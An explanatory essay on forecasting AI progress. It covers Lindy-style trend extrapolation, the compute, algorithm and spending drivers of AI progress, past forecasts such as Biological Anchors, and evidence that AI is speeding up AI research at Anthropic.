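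The trend in processor clock speeds ended because of heat. Engineers had lowered the voltage whenever they shrank transistors, which kept the power used per square centimetre roughly constant. By the early 2000s they could not lower it much further without current leaking through the transistors, so faster clocks produced more heat than they could remove cheaply. Engineers knew the physics in advance, but the timing surprised even Intel, which had to cancel a 4-gigahertz version of the Pentium 4 in 2004.

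Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as the result of many successive S-curves, one for each new technique. The industry also planned its research to keep up with the law and paid heavily to do so, since the cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years. A forecast made in 2000 that clock speeds would keep rising would have been wrong within five years, even though transistor counts grew for decades.

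### Expecting a trend to last as long again

When they don't understand what causes a trend, some forecasters expect it to continue for as long as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of this rule in 1993. It is also called Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen whose customers speculated about comedians' careers.

Gott's argument assumes that we come across a trend at a random point in its life. Suppose it has lasted *T* years so far and will last *D* years in total. The share of its life that has passed, T/D, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *t* more years if *D* is no greater than T + t, which means that T/D is at least T/(T + t). The probability of this is

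1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI, dating the current trend from 2019. With *T* = 7 and *t* = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the current trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, then as of May 2026 it had about a 54% chance of ending within two years. The later date is easy to defend, because Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and progress appears to have sped up in 2024. The rule also doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down when the trend ends. The airspeed trend that ended in 1956 was followed by a much faster one, so the 54% includes the chance that AI progress speeds up.

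Alexander says that we should expect the trend to continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves too much probability on extremely long durations. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the median and the average can't both equal the time elapsed. If the average remaining time is to equal *T*, the chance of lasting at least *t* more years has to be

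(T / (T + t))²

For a seven-year-old trend, this version gives a 40% chance of ending within two years, nearly twice Alexander's figure. The median time remaining is 2.9 years. Both versions fit the idea that a trend will last about as long as it already has, and that idea gives no reason to prefer either one. Even with the original version, the 95% range for the time a seven-year-old trend has left is about two months to 273 years.

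The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's derivation in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He agrees that about half of a random group of dogs are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this doesn't give a 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28, because once we know a dog's age, we should use what we know about how long dogs live. In 1999 Caves offered Gott six $1,000 bets, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that six dogs older than ten would not reach twice their age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six.

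Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole group, not to the oldest dogs. Caves agrees, but points out that Gott uses the rule to predict how much longer particular things of known age will last. Caves accepts that use only when we can't identify any relevant time scale. People also rarely notice a technology trend at a random moment. They start to ask when it will end after it has become impressive or expensive.

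Ord gives a different justification for expecting older trends to last longer. Suppose half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance. A new trend then has a 42% chance of ending within two years. Among trends that have already lasted seven years, nearly all those with the 50% chance are gone, so the chance of ending within the next two years is only 10%. Each trend's yearly chance of ending stays the same, but its survival is evidence that this chance was low from the start. If we see a trend only because it lasted, though, its long record may be a result of how we chose it and provide little evidence of how long it will continue.

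Ord also shows where this justification fails. If a trend's chance of ending each year never falls below some fixed level, further years of survival eventually stop being evidence that it will last longer. If that chance rises exponentially with age, as the risk of death does in old people, the effect disappears altogether. This could be true of AI progress if the risk of a break grows in proportion to the exponentially rising cost of each further step. A long record of progress would then be no reason to expect an equally long future.

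## What drives the trend, and what could slow it or speed it up?

Lindy's law is a rule for people who know nothing about the causes of a trend. AI forecasters do know some of the causes. Developers spend more on training every year, chips get cheaper, and researchers find algorithms that need less computing power for the same result. Multiplying the three gives effective compute:

E = S · P · A

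Effective compute is the product of the money spent on a training run, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these imply that training compute, the computing power used to train a model, grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures for leading language models. Algorithms are harder to measure, but Epoch has estimated that they improve about threefold a year. With fivefold growth in training compute, this means effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

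On the rough assumption that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the contributions add up:

yearly gain = m · (log 5 + log 3)

More compute accounts for 59% of this gain and better algorithms for 41%. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, the gain would fall to m · (log 2 + log 3), which is 66% of what it was. An index that rose 14 points a year would rise about 9, and a time horizon that doubled every four months would double every six.

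The estimate for algorithms is the least certain number here. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. The same slowdown in compute would cut progress by 42% at the lowest growth rate and by 28% at the highest.

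The calculation also leaves out the computing power researchers need to test ideas for better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which computing power for experiments and researchers' labour are about equally important. The last column below therefore assumes that growing compute accounts for half of algorithmic progress, and that this half slows down along with training compute.

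| Growth in compute | Possible cause | Doubling time of the horizon if algorithms improve as before | Doubling time if half of algorithmic progress depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | Present trend | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.5 times | Training grows only as fast as chip sales | 5.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 2 times | The example above | 6 months | 7.3 months |
| 1.49 times | Spending stays level while chips get cheaper | 7.2 months | 10 months |
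| None | Developers add no computing power | 10 months | 20 months |

The slowdown in the last column would arrive gradually, since developers would keep using the chips they already had.

### Compute forecasts that were too fast and too slow

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. The trend line was based on 15 systems.

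In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey warned in July 2018 that the growth in training compute would soon become unaffordable. According to the forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Extending the trend would have given a forecast too high by a factor of at least 500. Growth later resumed, though. Epoch AI found that compute for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year after roughly 2018, and its newer estimate is fivefold a year since 2020.

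Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 made the opposite mistake. They knew about the 2018 trend, and one team calculated that the largest training run of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to keep up with it, while GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Another team observed that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years. Others thought that investors would become less willing to provide money, or that cheaper chips and better algorithms would let companies spend less.

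The researcher Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's forecasts into a model Epoch AI published in 2023. The model estimates when AI will become transformative, here meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year.

| Input or result | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |
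| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

Spending made the largest difference to the dates, closely followed by algorithms. Spending doubles every 6.6 years if it grows 11% a year, but every 6.6 months at the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch now measures. The tournament's rates are averages up to 2050, so a few fast years alone don't refute them. But if a training run cost $35 million in 2024, the superforecasters' median, and that cost grew 11% a year, it would reach about $530 million in 2050. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was $60 million, which would pass $530 million in 2025 at 3.5-fold annual growth. Epoch's default growth rate was also far below the rate it later measured.

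Expectations of slow growth in inputs only partly explain why the tournament's participants were cautious about AI. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' numbers, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the corresponding figures were 65% and 16%. Most participants evidently did not believe that more compute and better algorithms would lead to transformative AI as readily as the model assumes.

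### The biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 was the best-known forecast of this kind. It estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that matches people, and when developers would be able to afford it. Cotra averaged several guesses, based on biology, of the computing required. One started from the computing done by a human brain. Another was 10⁴⁵ operations, based on the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. For comparison, GPT-3 had required about 10²³ operations. The report's median date was in the 2050s, but by 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040.

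*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates for spending and the price of computing were close. Her largest error was in algorithms. She expected them to improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. That error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

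Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study of AlexNet. By 2019, researchers could match its 2012 performance with 1/44 of the computing, which means the computing needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Cotra lowered this rate because many people had worked directly on that narrow benchmark, and nobody could yet train a transformative AI and measure the savings. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Forethought lists efficiency doubling times of four to six months for translation and four months for Go. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

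The growth rates mattered more to the forecast than the strange biological targets that critics had mostly attacked. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve powers of ten. Crossing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, giving a date of 2042, and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, giving 2032. These dates are close to those of a more elaborate 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which gave 2043 with his inputs and 2030 with Epoch's. By contrast, an error of a whole power of ten in the target moves the date by less than two years.

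Cotra's decision to lower the AlexNet figure explains less than the choice of study, because even the unadjusted figure would have given about 2038 in this calculation. She also entered key growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, pointed out that this made the forecast overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

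A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments suggested instead that social pressure may have led Cotra to settle on a respectable-sounding date in advance, and that she would have offset a higher figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. He noted that when she moved her date to 2040, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that almost no other data on algorithms existed in 2020 and that the remaining inputs were about right. The error is large enough to explain the late date without any bias, which favours Alexander's account.

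Alexander is less convincing when he treats the corrected date of 2030 as a success because it matches current opinion. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can check the date yet, and models like this one have considerably influenced current opinion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, find that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. They want independent groups to test such models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

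### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that a training run cost $60 million in 2023 and that this cost grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run would cost about $2.6 billion in 2026 and $390 billion in 2030. Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Spending on single runs can therefore keep growing at this rate for a few more years, but is very unlikely to do so for ten unless AI makes the economy much larger.

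The growth could end sooner if investors lose confidence. Alexander guesses that this would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy up its rivals' data centres and hire their researchers. A reader objected that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the industry would add about the same amount of computing power each year. Compute would then grow linearly, by a smaller percentage each year.

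Chip production already grows more slowly than training compute. Epoch finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If a company started with 10% of the world's computing power and grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, and it would need more than the entire total after a little over three years. Epoch expects the leading companies to approach this kind of limit within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production.

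Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because beyond that length a company does better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, compute that now grows fivefold a year would grow about 3.6-fold, and yearly progress would drop by about an eighth. The drop would be a fifth using Epoch's other estimate, which attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Companies could offset the drop by using more chips at once.

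The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. The largest known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would grow a little more than twofold a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, developers would have to spread runs over several sites or train for longer. Because a gigawatt site that is to open before the end of 2028 must already be under construction, forecasters can see a shortage of large sites coming about two years ahead, unlike a shortage of ideas.

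### Data and the "scaling wall"

In 2022, several tournament forecasters expected a shortage of text to stop models from growing. They cited research from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which implied that there would not be enough text to efficiently train models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One forecaster wrote that text-based systems might be "hitting a wall", though he was unsure why that would last. But training compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

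In late 2024, news reports again said that AI progress was hitting a wall, because larger models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Epoch's index suggests that the reports were right about this weakness but misleading about the field as a whole. Developers got around the weakness by training models to reason. Since September 2024, the record on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with only 6 for models without this training. A forecaster who studied only the older method would have predicted less than half of the progress that followed.

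Developers may not always find a way around such obstacles. Reasoning was a new use for computing power, and while it took only a small share, it could grow faster than the total supply. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as that supply.

### Deliberate pauses

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't check the original date or the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

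A single six-week delay moves later milestones back by six weeks, about a third of the time the time horizon takes to double, but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Making researchers wait to use every new model can lower the rate. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. A two-week wait would leave its researchers without the newest model for about a third of the time, although they could still use the previous one. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would always be using a model at least one generation behind the newest.

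Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which delayed the public record of AI progress but didn't necessarily slow the company's research. Delays like this can leave public charts behind what developers have.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company's statements on whether it has reached that point have changed within a year. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released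 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in a filing the next day, the company declared the threshold met on the basis of expected future models.

The best outside evidence is METR's October 2026 assessment, which found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

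The result is less certain than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is measurement error. According to Infobae, METR also said that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

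METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, which could have started the acceleration but do not explain why it lasted. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of this reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details would help competitors go faster.

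Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better algorithms supply only part of progress. If they supply half and compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute, tripling it takes nine times the labour.

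| Total progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra guesses that the true figure at Anthropic is now about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A figure of ten means each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes, which is far more than having ten assistants.

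*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, even though they agree with Cotra's figure. In a more careful survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. They estimated a multiple of 1.3 for March 2025 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. According to the table, doubling the value of their work would speed up total progress by only about 20%.

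Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than anything those respondents had used, so both surveys could be right. But a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI records that Naam cites, though Anthropic and OpenAI may differ. In those records, agents working alone still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is correct, a threefold gain in labour is enough, which would resolve most of the conflict.

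Forecasters had generally expected a smaller speed-up. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

AI research by AI could make progress accelerate again and again, because better models would do more research and so produce still better models. The obstacle is that discoveries get harder. Forethought examines which effect wins once AI has taken over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort so far doubles the efficiency of algorithms *r* times. With twice the efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time needed for each doubling of efficiency is then the time for the one before, multiplied by

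2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, much as in the accelerating curve behind AI 2027. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and progress slows. Forethought thinks *r* is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Forethought assumes that efficiency doubles about every six months, midway between estimates of four and eight months.

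A limited number of experiments could reverse the result. If experiments matter as much as labour and their number stays fixed, the 1 in the exponent becomes one half. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the one before, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. Forethought replies that better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If the compute needed for an experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the original formula would hold. Training a new model also takes months, which limits how quickly one generation can help to build the next.

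These formulas assume full automation, which Anthropic has not reached. Its staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, and McCandlish summarised the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. As long as people have to do part of the work, they limit the pace, as they did in Demirer and colleagues' data on software releases. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

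Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public data do not yet show compounding. Anthropic's scores have risen about twice as steeply since October 2025 as before, which is a single change of slope. Estimates of that change have increased, from a factor of at least 1.5 in a September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in a later one on Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's assessment. METR attributes its higher figure to new data from unreleased models. The new data could be the first sign that the slope is still increasing, or just better evidence of the slope already reached.
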